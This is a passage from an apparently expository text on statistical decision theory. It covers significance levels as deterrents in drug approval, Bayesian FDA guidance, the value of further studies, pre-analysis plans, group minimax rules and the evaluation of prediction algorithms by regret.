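If the trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the company breaks even when the chance of approval is 5 per cent. Under a test with a 10 per cent level, a useless drug would bring in $100 million on average, so the company would run the trial. Under a 2.5 per cent test, it would bring in only $25 million on average, which is $25 million less than the trial costs, so the company would not run it. The highest level that deters useless drugs is therefore the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval.

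Harmful drugs are even less likely to pass than useless ones, so the test also deters companies from testing them. Any drug with a real benefit has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a 5 per cent test, which makes its trial worth running. In this model, a regulator with a 5 per cent error rate makes no false approvals, because nobody tests a useless drug. A company would also lose money by repeating trials until a useless drug passed. Under a 2.5 per cent test, it would need 40 trials on average, and would spend $2 billion to earn $1 billion.

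The plain minimax criterion is also more useful in this model than when the planner faces only Nature, where it keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show. In an earlier version of the argument, Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, proves that every test strict enough to deter bad drugs is minimax for the regulator, whose worst result is then zero. The least strict of these tests is the best, because extra strictness only reduces approvals of good drugs. A drug whose true effect is 2.5 standard errors passes a 5 per cent test 80 per cent of the time, but a 1 per cent test only 57 per cent of the time. With the costs above, a 1 per cent test would also discourage companies from testing any drug with an effect below about 0.7 standard errors.

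A regulator with a prior over the drugs that companies might propose would always choose a test slightly more lenient than the deterrent test. Relaxing the deterrent test slightly attracts only drugs that do very little harm, and it raises the chance of approval for every good drug. As the share of bad drugs in the prior approaches one, the best test for this regulator approaches the deterrent test. Tetenov finds such a pessimistic prior reasonable because almost anybody can think of a useless innovation. He adds that a regulator has trouble forming a better-informed prior when its existing tests already deter most bad proposals, because it doesn't see the proposals it deters.

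### If the regulator judges each file afresh

Suppose the announced cut-off has deterred companies with useless drugs, so only good drugs have been tested. One drug's estimate falls just below the cut-off. The company has already spent its $50 million on the trial, so a rejection cannot deter it. The regulator also knows that the drug is good, because it was tested at all. If the regulator now considers only what is best for patients, it should approve this drug and every other one submitted, whatever the data. Companies that foresee this will start testing useless drugs.

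Suppose every good drug has an effect of 2.5 standard errors, and every useless drug does as much harm, through its price and side effects, as a good one does good. The regulator approves a drug if the expected benefit, given the evidence submitted, exceeds the expected harm. Companies have an unlimited supply of useless drugs, and they keep submitting them until the regulator becomes suspicious enough to raise its cut-off to 1.645 standard errors, which only 5 per cent of useless drugs pass. A result at that cut-off is 2.7 times as probable for a good drug as for a useless one, so the regulator chooses it when useless drugs outnumber good ones by 2.7 to 1. For every 100 good drugs in trials there are then about 268 useless ones, and the regulator approves 80 of the good drugs and 13 of the useless ones. If it could commit itself to a cut-off that slightly less than 5 per cent of useless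 drugs would pass, companies would stop submitting them, and it would approve almost the same number of good drugs and no useless ones.

Commitment helps this regulator even though it has a prior and updates it by Bayes' theorem. The water authority with a single prior had no use for commitment because its rule could not affect whether the well was safe. The regulator's rule does affect which drugs are submitted for approval, and the regulator gives up that influence if it chooses the rule after seeing the data.

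Real regulators commit only partly to a decision rule before seeing the data. *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, by Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (March 2026), cites a survey of 912 FDA applications. The agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning, and it approved some drugs on further review because it had reinterpreted old evidence. The paper also mentions Moderna's mRNA influenza vaccine. In February 2026 an FDA official refused to accept the application because Moderna had not compared the vaccine with high-dose competitors in older adults, and the agency reversed the decision about a week later. Further reviews can correct mistakes, but a company will include them when it estimates its chance of approval. If a trial costs $50 million and approval brings a $1 billion profit, testing a useless drug is profitable on average when the chance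 of approval is above 5 per cent. If 2.5 per cent of useless drugs pass the test and another 5 per cent win approval on review, the total is 7.5 per cent, and testing them becomes profitable again.

### Is 2.5 per cent the right level?

Phase III trials, the last before approval, are the expensive ones. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, uses a 2003 survey of drug companies to estimate their average cost at $119.2 million per drug. He takes the average profit from an approved drug to be about $802 million, which gives a deterrent level of 14.9 per cent. Drugs in the top tenth by sales sell 5.5 times as much as the average, so their deterrent level is lower, at 2.7 per cent.

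The usual 2.5 per cent is therefore about right for a very profitable drug and much stricter than necessary for an average one. A stricter test rejects more drugs that work. A drug with an effect of 2.5 standard errors passes a 2.5 per cent test 71 per cent of the time, but would pass a 14.9 per cent test 93 per cent of the time. Tetenov's argument therefore supports announcing a level and keeping to it, but gives little support for using the same level for every drug. If the level has to stay the same, he suggests, the regulator can change companies' costs and profits instead, as the US Orphan Drug Act tries to do for rare diseases. Setting a separate level for each drug would be difficult, because companies would have a reason to overstate their costs and understate their expected profits.

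The assumption that companies know how good their drugs are is more doubtful. According to an industry profile that Tetenov reproduces, only 16 per cent of medicines that reach clinical trials win approval. He shows that the deterrent still works when companies are uncertain, provided the data are normally distributed and profits do not rise faster and faster with a drug's quality. If profits do rise that way, the deterrent can fail. In his example, approval is worth nothing to the company if the drug is harmful, 1 unit if it is useless and 10 if it is good, and the trial costs half a unit. The deterrent level is then 50 per cent. A company that gives its drug a 10 per cent chance of being good, and otherwise expects it to be harmful, gains 0.34 units on average by running the trial. The regulator gains 1 unit from approving a good drug and loses 1 from approving a harmful one, so it loses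 0.06 units on average. Drug companies often bet on a small chance of a very large profit, so this exception could matter a good deal.

Later models change what the regulator can do or what the company can test. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus ask when a company that tests several hypotheses should face a stricter significance level for each. Suppose a company tests one drug for two diseases, and each approval is worth $1 billion. If the trial costs $50 million however many diseases it covers, a useless drug tested at the 5 per cent level for each disease brings in $100 million on average, twice the cost of the trial. The level has to drop to 2.5 per cent for each disease to remove that profit. If the second disease adds another $50 million to the cost, 5 per cent for each is still strict enough. They conclude that corrections for multiple tests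 are appropriate to the extent that research costs do not rise with the number of hypotheses.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2022 model by Bates and others in which the regulator can also make the company's payoff depend on the data, so approval need not be all or nothing. A regulator could grant a full licence worth $1 billion after results that a useless drug would produce 2.5 per cent of the time, and a restricted licence worth $250 million after weaker results that it would produce another 10 per cent of the time. A useless drug would then earn an average of $25 million from each kind of licence. The total of $50 million equals the cost of the trial, so the company still could not expect to profit from testing a useless drug. Some good drugs that narrowly miss a full licence would reach some patients.

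### The size of the losses

Many critics of the conventional error rates consider a simpler decision, in which someone has the data and must choose a treatment. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) repeats three objections that he and Tetenov made in 2016. First, the theory of testing gives no reason to tolerate a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing a better treatment but only a 5 per cent chance of adopting a worse one. Second, it ignores how much patients lose from each error. Third, it is designed for a choice between two treatments, but clinicians often have more.

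The second objection is the most serious, because a 10 per cent chance of missing a benefit matters far more when the drug would save 50 lives per 1,000 patients than when it would save one.

One can defend a 5 per cent test within regret theory by giving extra weight to harm from wrongly adopting a new treatment. Tetenov calculated the required weight in 2012. The expected regret of a 5 per cent test peaks at 0.84 standard errors when the new treatment is better, but at only 0.0082 standard errors when it is worse. The
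second peak occurs when the new treatment is worse by about 0.4 standard errors and passes the test 2 per cent of the time. A minimax-regret planner balances the two peaks, so she would choose this test only if she weighted the loss from adopting a worse treatment 102.4 times as heavily as the loss from rejecting a better one.

| One-sided level of the test | Weight on wrong adoption, counting errors only | Weight on wrong adoption, using regret |
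|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 19 | 102 |
| 2.5% | 39 | 280 |
| 1% | 99 | 970 |

The middle column shows the weights needed by a minimax planner who counts every error of one kind as equally bad, however small the difference between the treatments. The last column uses regret, which counts approving a slightly worse treatment as a small loss. Its weights are larger because treatments much worse than the old one almost never pass the test, so the worse treatments that do pass are usually only slightly worse. A patient who weighs losses three times as heavily as equal gains would want a 34 per cent test. The 2.5 per cent level corresponds to a factor of 280, and it is unlikely that anyone who chose that level had so large a factor in mind.

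The factor is strong evidence against the usual test as a way for a clinician to choose between two treatments already on the market. Her choice comes too late to deter anyone from running a trial, and Manski's paper is mainly about decisions like hers. The factor is weaker evidence against the test as a condition of approval, because the regret calculation assumes a fixed supply of drugs. A regulator that approved every drug with a positive estimate would approve half of all useless drugs. If approval is worth $1 billion, a company that spent $50 million on a trial of a useless drug would then earn $500 million from it on average.

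Manski extends his criticism to drug approval, where he says hypothesis testing is entrenched. He blames doctors' brief training in statistics, biostatisticians who reject unconventional methods, and the journals, funders and regulators that make convention almost a requirement. This explanation is compatible with Tetenov's. A convention that every company knows and every agency applies is a credible commitment, though its significance level may still be wrong.

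### Posterior probabilities in place of error rates

The draft that FDA issued in January 2026 would let some companies use a different kind of criterion. It is not binding, and it concerns trials whose main analysis is Bayesian. In such a trial, the company usually promises to show that

Pr(d > a | data) > c

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required posterior probability. The agency describes three ways to choose these numbers.

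- The company can set c so that a useless drug still passes no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. If the prior is flat and the estimate is normally distributed, c is 97.5 per cent, and the rule is exactly the same as the conventional test.
- If the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, the company and the agency can use the posterior probability directly. A 98 per cent probability that the drug works leaves a 2 per cent probability that it does not, and they must decide whether that is low enough for the disease in question.
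- They can set the criterion to minimise expected loss, counting the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from failing to approve an effective one. This would answer Manski's complaint about the size of losses, if they could agree on the loss function.

The second approach can raise the conventional error rate well above 2.5 per cent. Suppose an earlier trial of the same size gave an estimate of 1.5 standard errors, and the company uses that trial as its prior. The posterior probability of a benefit then exceeds 97.5 per cent if the new estimate is above 1.27 standard errors. A useless drug would produce such an estimate 10 per cent of the time. The agency accepts that its usual limit may not be appropriate when a company borrows information in this way. Gelman and colleagues call this a major break from the past and agree with it, because earlier trials may already conflict with the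 assumption that the drug has no effect.

Companies using such a criterion also report different figures about the design, such as the probability that the drug works given that the trial succeeds, averaged over the prior. The factory buyer was interested in this kind of frequency once she had rejected a batch. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) welcomes the draft as the agency's first proposal of purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance.

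The agency had already approved a product on this basis. Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria, helps prevent repeated infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. The main analysis of its Phase III trial used a Bayesian model to combine the new data with data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial, whereas a conventional test would have used the new data alone. The agency accepted this analysis as support for the product's effectiveness and approved Rebyota in 2022.

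Combining trials does not have to weaken the deterrent. In the example above, a company with a lucky first result has a 10 per cent chance of getting a useless drug approved. That chance is worth $100 million, so the company will pay $50 million for the second trial. But before the first trial, the company does not know whether it will be lucky. If it must combine the two trials whatever the first one shows, a useless drug passes at most 2.5 per cent of the time, for an average profit of at most $25 million before trial costs. A company that knows its drug is useless will not start if the first trial costs more than that.

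If the company can look at the first result and then choose between the combined analysis and an ordinary test of the second trial, the chance that a useless drug passes changes to about 4 per cent. The draft calls for companies to specify and justify the prior in advance, and notes that it can help to settle the method of borrowing before anyone involved has seen the earlier results. Gelman and his coauthors likewise consider it crucial to agree on the criterion for success beforehand. A regulator should care when the criterion was written down because it has to deal with companies' choices, even though the timing would not matter to a Bayesian analysing the data alone.

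### Buying more data

A drug may fail its test only because the trial was too small. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) therefore adds a third option, paying for another study, to the choice between adopting a policy and keeping the status quo. This brings the problem closer to Wald's sequential test, in which the inspector could always examine another item.

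Suppose the first study gives a normally distributed estimate of the policy's effect, with standard error s. A second study would have a fixed cost, measured in the same units as the effect. The planner wants to minimise her maximum expected regret, including the cost of the second study. Her best rule has a cut-off τ. She adopts the policy if the estimate is at least τ standard errors above zero, rejects it if the estimate is at least τ standard errors below zero, and otherwise runs the second study. She then adopts the policy if the combined estimate is positive and rejects it if the combined estimate is negative.

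The cut-off falls as the second study becomes more expensive. If the study were free, she would always run it, and if it cost too much, she would decide by the sign of the first estimate. For any given estimate, the second study is therefore worth buying only below a break-even cost, which Epanomeritakis and Viviano call the *A-value*. The A-value rises with the p-value when the standard error is fixed. It also rises in proportion to the standard error for a given p-value, because a less precise study makes larger mistakes possible.

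The conventional cut-off of 1.96 is the best one only if a second study would have a particular cost. That cost is 0.15 per cent of a standard error if the second study would be as precise as the first, and 7 per cent if it would reveal the exact effect. Suppose a drug is meant for 100,000 patients, the first trial measures its effect on survival with a standard error of one percentage point, and the health authority values a life at $10 million. One standard error is then worth $10 billion, and 1.96 is the right cut-off if an equally precise second trial costs $15 million. For a drug with only 10,000 patients, the second trial would have to cost $1.5 million. If it costs more, the authority should accept weaker evidence.

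These figures leave out the benefits that patients miss while they wait, and this omission matters a great deal for good drugs. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider it acceptable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy, and give typical drug approvals as an example. But in Tetenov's figures, Phase III trials last two or three years and sales last twenty or more. If a second trial delays a drug by a tenth of its useful life, and the drug's true effect is one standard error, patients lose a tenth of a standard error, which is more than 60 times the cost of the study that would justify 1.96.

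Epanomeritakis and Viviano apply the A-value to 42 evaluations of programmes that give poor households unconditional cash. They measure the benefit by monthly household consumption and assume that $10 million is spent on each programme and the gains last a year. The median A-value is about $3,500, so for most programmes the existing evidence is strong enough unless another study is extremely cheap. The mean is about $310,000 because a few programmes have very high values. If a second study costs $500,000, it is worth running for only three of the 42 programmes.

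They also consider a funder who can pay for ten follow-up studies. The ten programmes with the largest A-values include eight of the ten with the largest p-values. One difference is that choosing by A-value includes a programme in Bangladesh, with a p-value of 0.28, instead of one in Kenya, with a p-value of 0.38. The Kenyan result is less conclusive by the usual standard, but its standard error is only a tenth as large, so a mistake there would probably cost less. The A-values are about $198,000 for Bangladesh and $30,000 for Kenya.

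A programme in Nepal has the highest A-value, $6.8 million. Its estimated effect is −3.9 dollars of monthly consumption for every $100 transferred, with a standard error of 37. Epanomeritakis and Viviano compare the A-value with an *empirical Bayes* method, which uses all 42 programmes to estimate a prior. Under that method, the Nepalese estimate gets almost no weight and the expected gain is about $3. The programme ranks near the bottom for further study, since a second estimate as noisy as the first would hardly ever change the decision. The empirical Bayes answer is more convincing here, because an effect of one standard error would mean that a household spent almost $450 more in a year for every $100 it had received, and nobody who works on cash transfers expects that. The A-value is so high because the planner has no prior that would rule out such an effect.

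In simulations based on the 42 programmes, choosing follow-up studies by A-value produced more welfare than choosing them by the empirical Bayes method for most budgets. However, Epanomeritakis and Viviano set the true effect of each programme equal to its estimate, even in Nepal, where the estimate is nearly all noise. The simulated programmes therefore differ from one another more than the real ones probably do, which puts the empirical Bayes method at a disadvantage because it assumes the programmes are similar.

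The rule behind the A-value treats adoption and rejection symmetrically, so a policy with no effect has an even chance of eventually being adopted. For a charity choosing among programmes it already knows about, this does no harm beyond the cost of the studies, because adopting such a policy has no regret. A drug regulator that used the rule would attract useless drugs, because even a company that had to pay for both trials would spend at most $100 million for an even chance of $1 billion.

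## A pre-analysis plan for a policy experiment

A drug regulator gains by committing to a decision rule in advance because the rule affects which drugs companies test. Researchers who evaluate social programmes often commit in advance too, although their commitment cannot change whether a programme works. Before they see any outcomes, they write a *pre-analysis plan*, which sets out how they will analyse the data. Such a plan can help when the people who will use the results disagree with one another or do not trust the researchers to report everything.

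### What the researchers fix in advance

Suppose a government wants to know whether a job-training course raises employment. The researchers choose how many people to train and how many to leave untrained, and draw lots to decide who gets a place. They name the main outcome, such as having a job a year later, and the test they will apply to it. Many plans also cover variables, data cleaning and regression specifications, which Olken (2015) mentions in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*. He argues that specifying the analysis in advance makes data mining much less of a problem if researchers must also report every result they specified.

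The sample size depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. Armstrong and colleagues set out the calculation. For a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, that effect must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors. If about half of people would have a job without the programme, and the researchers want to detect a rise of 5 percentage points, the standard error can be no more than about 2 points. This takes about 1,240 people in each group, and detecting a rise of 2.5 points would take four times as many. One standard guide suggests choosing the smallest effect that would make the programme worth its cost. In practice, researchers often start from the sample they can afford and calculate what effect it could detect.

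They then file the plan in a public registry. Some journals, including the Journal of Development Economics, also consider *registered reports*, which they accept or reject based on the plan, before anyone knows the results.

### Two officials and one study

Savage thought a single person should decide with a prior, but in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954) he also suggested a use for minimax in groups. His model is a jury, whose members share the values written into the law but disagree about the facts, and who must reach one verdict. Each member uses his own prior to judge how far a rule falls short of the one he would have chosen alone. The *group minimax rule* makes the largest of these shortfalls as small as possible.

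Suppose two officials must decide together whether to adopt the training course. The sceptic gives it a 10 per cent chance of working and the believer gives it 90 per cent. A study has an 80 per cent chance of being right, whether or not the course works. The loss is 1 if they adopt a useless course or reject a useful one, and 0.3 if they cannot agree.

| Rule | Sceptic's expected loss | Believer's expected loss |
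|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Always adopt | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Follow the study | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Deadlock | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Following the study gives each official an expected loss 0.1 higher than the rule he or she would have chosen alone. No other rule has a smaller maximum shortfall, because the average of the two officials' expected losses equals the expected loss of someone who gives the course an even chance, and that person's lowest possible expected loss is 0.2, which following the study achieves.

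Both officials therefore choose the rule over deadlock. The sceptic expects a negative result and the believer a positive one, each with 74 per cent probability, so each thinks the rule will probably lead to the decision they prefer.

If the result is positive, the sceptic raises his probability that the course works from 10 to only 31 per cent. He then calculates an expected loss of 0.69 from adopting it, so he would rather withdraw and accept the deadlock, which has a loss of 0.3. After a negative result, the believer still gives the course a 69 per cent chance of working, and she wants to withdraw for the same reason. If both are free to withdraw, one of them always will, and each ends up with a loss of 0.3 instead of an expected 0.2.

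Neither official has changed his or her mind about what to do. Before the study, the sceptic wanted to reject the course, and he still does. He promised to follow the study only because the believer made the same promise. Commitment therefore helps two people who each have a prior and update it correctly, whereas the bettor at Ellsberg's urn needed it to control her own later choice.

A penalty for withdrawing would hold them to the agreement if it were more than 0.39, the amount either would save by leaving. A more accurate study could also hold them to it. If the study were right 96 per cent of the time, the sceptic would give the course a 73 per cent chance of working after a positive result, and he would slightly prefer adopting it to deadlock. With normally distributed errors, that accuracy would require a little over four times as many people.

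### Savage's own doubts

Savage called his rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because it does not depend on how many people hold each opinion. With nine sceptics and one believer, the rule would still be to follow the study, although always rejecting the course would have a lower average expected loss, 0.18 instead of 0.20. He also noted that members might lie about their priors. If the sceptic claimed to give the course only a 1 per cent chance, the group minimax rule would reject it after about one positive result in ten, and the sceptic's true expected loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.19.

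Another difficulty, which the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti pointed out, is that people can accept a rule without coming closer to agreement on the facts. In Savage's example, Peter and Paul have to place a joint bet on which side won a vote. Each is almost certain that his own side won by 55 per cent to 45. They agree to look at 1,001 ballots and bet on the majority in the sample, because each thinks there is less than one chance in a thousand that the sample will mislead them. Yet if Peter is wrong about the vote, there is only about an even chance that the sample will lead him to give the truth a probability of at least 5 per cent.

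De Finetti remarked that the bettors could also let a tennis match decide the bet. If each thought himself much the better player, both would like this idea, although the match would have nothing to do with the vote. The two officials might likewise prefer tennis to the study. If each expected to win nine times in ten, both would put the expected loss at 0.18, while someone who gave the course an even chance of working would put it at 0.5. Unanimous consent is therefore weak evidence that a rule is good, since both sides may be overconfident. The study is a better basis for agreement because its error rate is 20 per cent whatever anyone believes about the course.

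Savage hoped to extend the argument to science, where the group is "a rather nebulous body of people", such as all the specialists in a field. One investigator plans a study on their behalf and allows for every opinion they would consider reasonable. Armstrong and colleagues apply this to an ordinary trial. Suppose the specialists assign a loss of 1 to falsely claiming an effect and 0.25 to missing an effect large enough for the study to detect, and agree that smaller effects do not matter. With a 5 per cent test and 80 per cent power, the expected loss is at most 0.05 for a specialist with any prior. If all the specialists would accept that expected loss, the power calculation gives the smallest sample that secures unanimous consent.

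But nobody has asked the specialists to agree to the plan. Savage thought it a serious objection that people will not abide by "disappointing contracts they might have made but didn't". Registering a plan puts pressure on the researchers to follow it, and a registered report also commits the journal. A sceptical reader is not bound by either, and can see a positive result and still think that the course probably does not work. In the preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" that the book had failed to justify.

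### Randomising for a sceptical audience

The officials took the design of their study as given. In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) consider how to design a study for an audience whose members have different priors. An experimenter who cares only about her own prior never needs to randomise, because she can choose the assignment of people to the two groups from which she expects to learn most. Yet experimenters go to great trouble to randomise, and economists often have to negotiate with the organisations that run the programmes to be allowed to do it.

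In the model, the experimenter chooses a design and a decision rule to maximise

λ × (expected welfare under her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected welfare under the least favourable prior in the audience)

Suppose the researcher gives the course to people in the north and uses people in the south for comparison. A reader who thinks the course works differently in the south will learn little about its effect there. She could choose another assignment to satisfy him, but any fixed assignment leaves another reader with a similar objection. Banerjee and colleagues assume that readers will not extrapolate freely to combinations of person and treatment that the experiment left out. Some reader then expects the final decision to fall short of the best one by at least ξ, and a larger study does not remove this shortfall if ξ stays the same.

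If she assigns a random half of N participants to training and then chooses the option with the better average outcome, every reader expects a shortfall of at most 1/√N. Randomising is therefore certain to be better once 1/√N is smaller than (1 − λ)ξ. In an example with outcomes of 0 or 1, Banerjee and colleagues construct an audience for which ξ is 1/8. If the experimenter gives her own prior and the audience equal weight, she should randomise in any study with more than 256 participants. A fixed assignment can be better in a small study, or in one that has to convince hardly anyone else. For example, a firm trying out a new machine may give it to its best team so that operators' mistakes do not distort the result.

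This argument depends on timing, as the case for randomising did in the foreign trial, because the readers have to approve the design before the draw. In a 2016 paper, Kasy instead let the least favourable prior depend on the result of the draw, and randomising then had no benefit. Banerjee and colleagues accept that readers who inspect the actual assignment may well object to it, perhaps because the training group happens to contain more graduates.

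Many experimenters draw several assignments and keep the most balanced, though they do not always report it. With K draws, the shortfall for any reader is still at most 2√(ln K / N), a bound that rises very slowly with K. Banerjee and colleagues suggest using no more draws than there are participants, and never more than 100. A hundred draws are over 99 per cent likely to include at least one of the most balanced 5 per cent of assignments. If an experimenter keeps drawing until the balance is perfect, only a few assignments may qualify, which leaves almost no randomisation.

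Their model explains the lottery but not the pre-analysis plan. They acknowledge that plans are hard to justify to a Bayesian reader who can see all the data, because he can run whatever analysis he likes.

### Results that the reader never sees

Readers often see only what researchers choose to report. Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, model a researcher who always wants a positive finding and a reader who wants a valid test. The researcher can leave results out but cannot falsify them, and the reader does not know which results the researcher has. If they had the same aims, they would not need a plan, because the researcher would report everything relevant. Kasy and Spiess give both the same prior, so their case for plans comes from conflicting interests, unlike the disagreement among Savage's officials, who shared the same interests but had different priors.

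In Kasy and Spiess's main example, a researcher may have estimates from two sites, each with a standard error of 1. The first site produces data with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. She knows which sites will produce data before she sees any results, but the reader does not. If she has both estimates, she can report the first, the second or their average, whichever is significant. A programme with no effect then appears significant at the 5 per cent level 11 per cent of the time. With ten sites, they find that the false positive rate is close to one half.

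| What the reader does | False positives if the effect is 0 | Detection if the effect is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever she reports | 7.5% | 56% |
| Insists on results from both sites | 2.3% | 31% |
| Considers only the first site | 4.5% | 40% |
| Lets her register the sites beforehand | 4.8% | 53% |

The reader can guard against false positives without a plan, but he then detects far fewer real effects, because he has to ignore the second site or reject every study that is missing data from one of the two sites. If the researcher registers the sites that she knows will produce data, he can use all of her results and still keep false positives below 5 per cent. The plan works because she has to write it before she knows which results will help her. Otherwise, she would name the sites that favoured the programme.

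Kasy and Spiess also show how the reader should enforce such a plan. He lets the researcher register any test whose false-positive rate is at most 5 per cent when all the data are available. If she later leaves out a result that the test needs, he assumes it was the one least favourable to her claim. Kasy and Spiess prove that no other rule he could enforce has a higher average power. The rule penalizes a researcher whose second site fails through bad luck, but if he made allowances for bad luck, she could claim bad luck whenever a result was inconvenient.

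### The case for flexibility

A careful plan takes a long time to write, partly because it has to provide for events that may never occur, such as too few people attending the course or answering the final survey. Five such yes-or-no questions give 32 combinations, each of which might need a different analysis. Kasy and Spiess don't model the time it takes to write a plan, but one of their calculations suggests that simple plans can do nearly as well as the best possible ones. They consider a researcher who will test two ways of motivating people to do a dull computer task, and use experts' forecasts as her prior. If she is sure to have both results, the best possible plan has an average power of 52 per cent and a simple one has 50 per cent. If the first result is available with a probability of only 0.5 and the second with a probability of 0.7, the figures are 32 and 26 per cent. The simple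 plan then uses only the second result and ignores the first even when it is available.

No plan can cover a finding that nobody thought of. Suppose the course has no effect on employment, but the researchers notice that many of the people they trained have moved to the capital. They should report this even though the plan did not mention migration, but presenting it as a planned test would be misleading, because a search through many outcomes is likely to turn up something significant by chance. Armstrong and colleagues describe a moderate position, which Banerjee and others defended in 2020, that allows exploratory analysis beyond the plan. Nobody committed to the exploratory analysis in advance, so its stated error rates do not have their usual meaning.

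Cases where researchers replace the analysis they planned are harder to handle. Lim and Park give the example of a researcher who registers a flexible estimator, finds the estimate too noisy, and switches to one that makes stronger assumptions. She may be right to switch, since she has learned something about the data. But a reader cannot easily tell whether she switched because the estimate was noisy or because she disliked the result. In the two-site example, suppose a researcher registers a test of the average across both sites. If she may switch to either site alone when that test fails, the false-positive rate goes back up to 11 per cent, the same as if she had registered nothing.

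A public plan at least lets readers see that she has switched, if somebody compares it with the paper. They can then ask for stronger evidence. If they know she would have considered only these three tests, they can keep the overall false-positive rate below 5 per cent by requiring an estimate 2.13 standard errors above zero in each, instead of 1.645. If they do not know what else she might have tried, they cannot calculate a cut-off this way. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) addresses valid inference for specifications that researchers did not register.

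### Readers who make their own decisions

Most readers of a study, unlike Savage's officials, do not have to act together. *A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2022) contrasts the classical model, in which the researcher's report directly determines the loss, with one in which readers learn from the report and then make their own decisions. Readers may differ in their priors or goals. In this model, a good report helps them all decide well by their own standards, and it need not recommend anything.

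Suppose the sceptic and the believer run separate regions. If they learn only whether the result was positive, the sceptic always rejects the course and the believer always adopts it. Each has an expected loss of 0.10, half the loss they accepted under the joint rule, even though the study influences neither decision. If the researchers publish the estimate itself, and its errors are normally distributed, a strong enough positive result can change the sceptic's mind. This happens about a third of the time if the course works, and his expected loss falls to 0.08. The same is true of the believer after a strongly negative result. A report that gave only "significant" or "not significant" would omit the information they need.

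Researchers can also report a probability distribution for the effect. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors* (2026) bounds the regret of readers who treat an approximate posterior as exact. Under some restrictions on the readers' priors and decisions, researchers can use a bootstrap distribution, which they obtain by resampling their data and recalculating the estimate many times.

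The researchers in Andrews and Shapiro's model still commit before they see the data, but only to what they will report. The sceptic and the believer could each use the estimate without first agreeing on what to do about the course, if they knew that the researchers would publish it whatever it was.

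## A prediction algorithm for data not yet seen

Researchers can depart from a registered plan after they see their results, but a computer program follows the instructions its designers wrote. Suppose a team writes a program to help hospitals decide which patients to send to a specialist. Each hospital will run it on its own past records and apply the result to new patients. The team will never see those records, so it has to choose in advance a rule that turns any set of records into an action.

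The designer's actual decision is which rule to use, so Dominitz and Manski, in their November 2026 paper, consider ex ante evaluation appropriate for algorithms. For people who can wait to see the data before deciding, they report the Bayesian objection to taking into account data that never occurred, but do not answer it.

### One data set or every possible one

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a prediction method by *cross-validation*, which needs only one data set.

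1. Split the records at random into several equal parts.
2. Fit the model to all the parts except one, and measure its errors on the part left out.
3. Do the same for every other part and average the errors.
4. Use the method with the lowest average.

Prediction competitions work in a similar way, except that a referee scores every entry on the same hidden test data. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* ("OOS" means "out-of-sample"), want to replace both practices. They would judge a method over all the training samples it might receive, all the populations that might produce those samples, and all the populations in which someone might use its predictions. They favour measuring performance by maximum regret, which a designer can compute by simulation.

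1. List the states. Each one describes both the population behind the records and the population of future patients.
2. For one state, simulate thousands of sets of records.
3. Apply the method to each set and note the regret of the action it picks.
4. Average these regrets to get the expected regret in that state.
5. Repeat this for every state and take the largest result.

This calculation requires a list of states but no real records. Cross-validation can be done without the list, but its result depends on which records happen to be in the sample. In an extreme case, a hospital has ten records, five of ill patients and five of healthy ones, and its method always predicts the more common outcome in the training records. The hospital leaves out one record at a time and predicts it from the other nine. When the omitted patient is ill, four ill patients and five healthy ones remain, so the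 method wrongly predicts "healthy". It is wrong about every healthy patient for the same reason. Cross-validation therefore gives an error rate of 100 per cent, although the method would be wrong only half the time in a population where half the patients are ill. Such a large distortion is rare with more records.

If the records are a random sample of the patients the hospital will treat, the cross-validation score, averaged over all the samples the hospital might have drawn, equals the method's expected error when it learns from slightly fewer records. Cross-validation is therefore a noisy estimate of performance in the true state, and Dominitz and Manski's conclusion that these tests "cannot yield generalizable lessons" is too strong. Maximum regret is the method's regret in the worst state on the designer's list. A hospital that trusts its records has good reason to care about how the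 method performs in the true state.

### Patients missing from the records

Cross-validation cannot show how a method will do on patients unlike those in the records. Suppose a hospital wants to predict what share of its patients will need to come back, but it has lost touch with 20 per cent of its past patients. Cross-validation on the other 80 per cent, scored by squared error, will favour the average of their outcomes. If all of the 80 per cent came back and none of the missing patients did, that average is too high by 20 percentage points.

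In 2017 Dominitz and Manski studied a *midpoint predictor*, which counts every missing outcome as one half. If r is the share of outcomes that the hospital observes and K is the number of them, its maximum regret is

¼ [r²/K + (1 − r)²]

With r = 0.8 and K = 100, this is 0.0116, compared with 0.04 for the average of the known outcomes. More records shrink only the first term, so even with unlimited data the two figures would be 0.01 and 0.04. Cross-validation would still favour the average of the known outcomes, because it never tests a method on the missing patients.

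Despite its guarantee, the midpoint predictor is sometimes less accurate than the average of the known outcomes. If 90 per cent of both groups came back, the midpoint predictor would give about 82 per cent, while the average would be about right. A hospital with good reason to think the missing patients were like the others would not want to use the midpoint predictor.

### Whether to refer a patient

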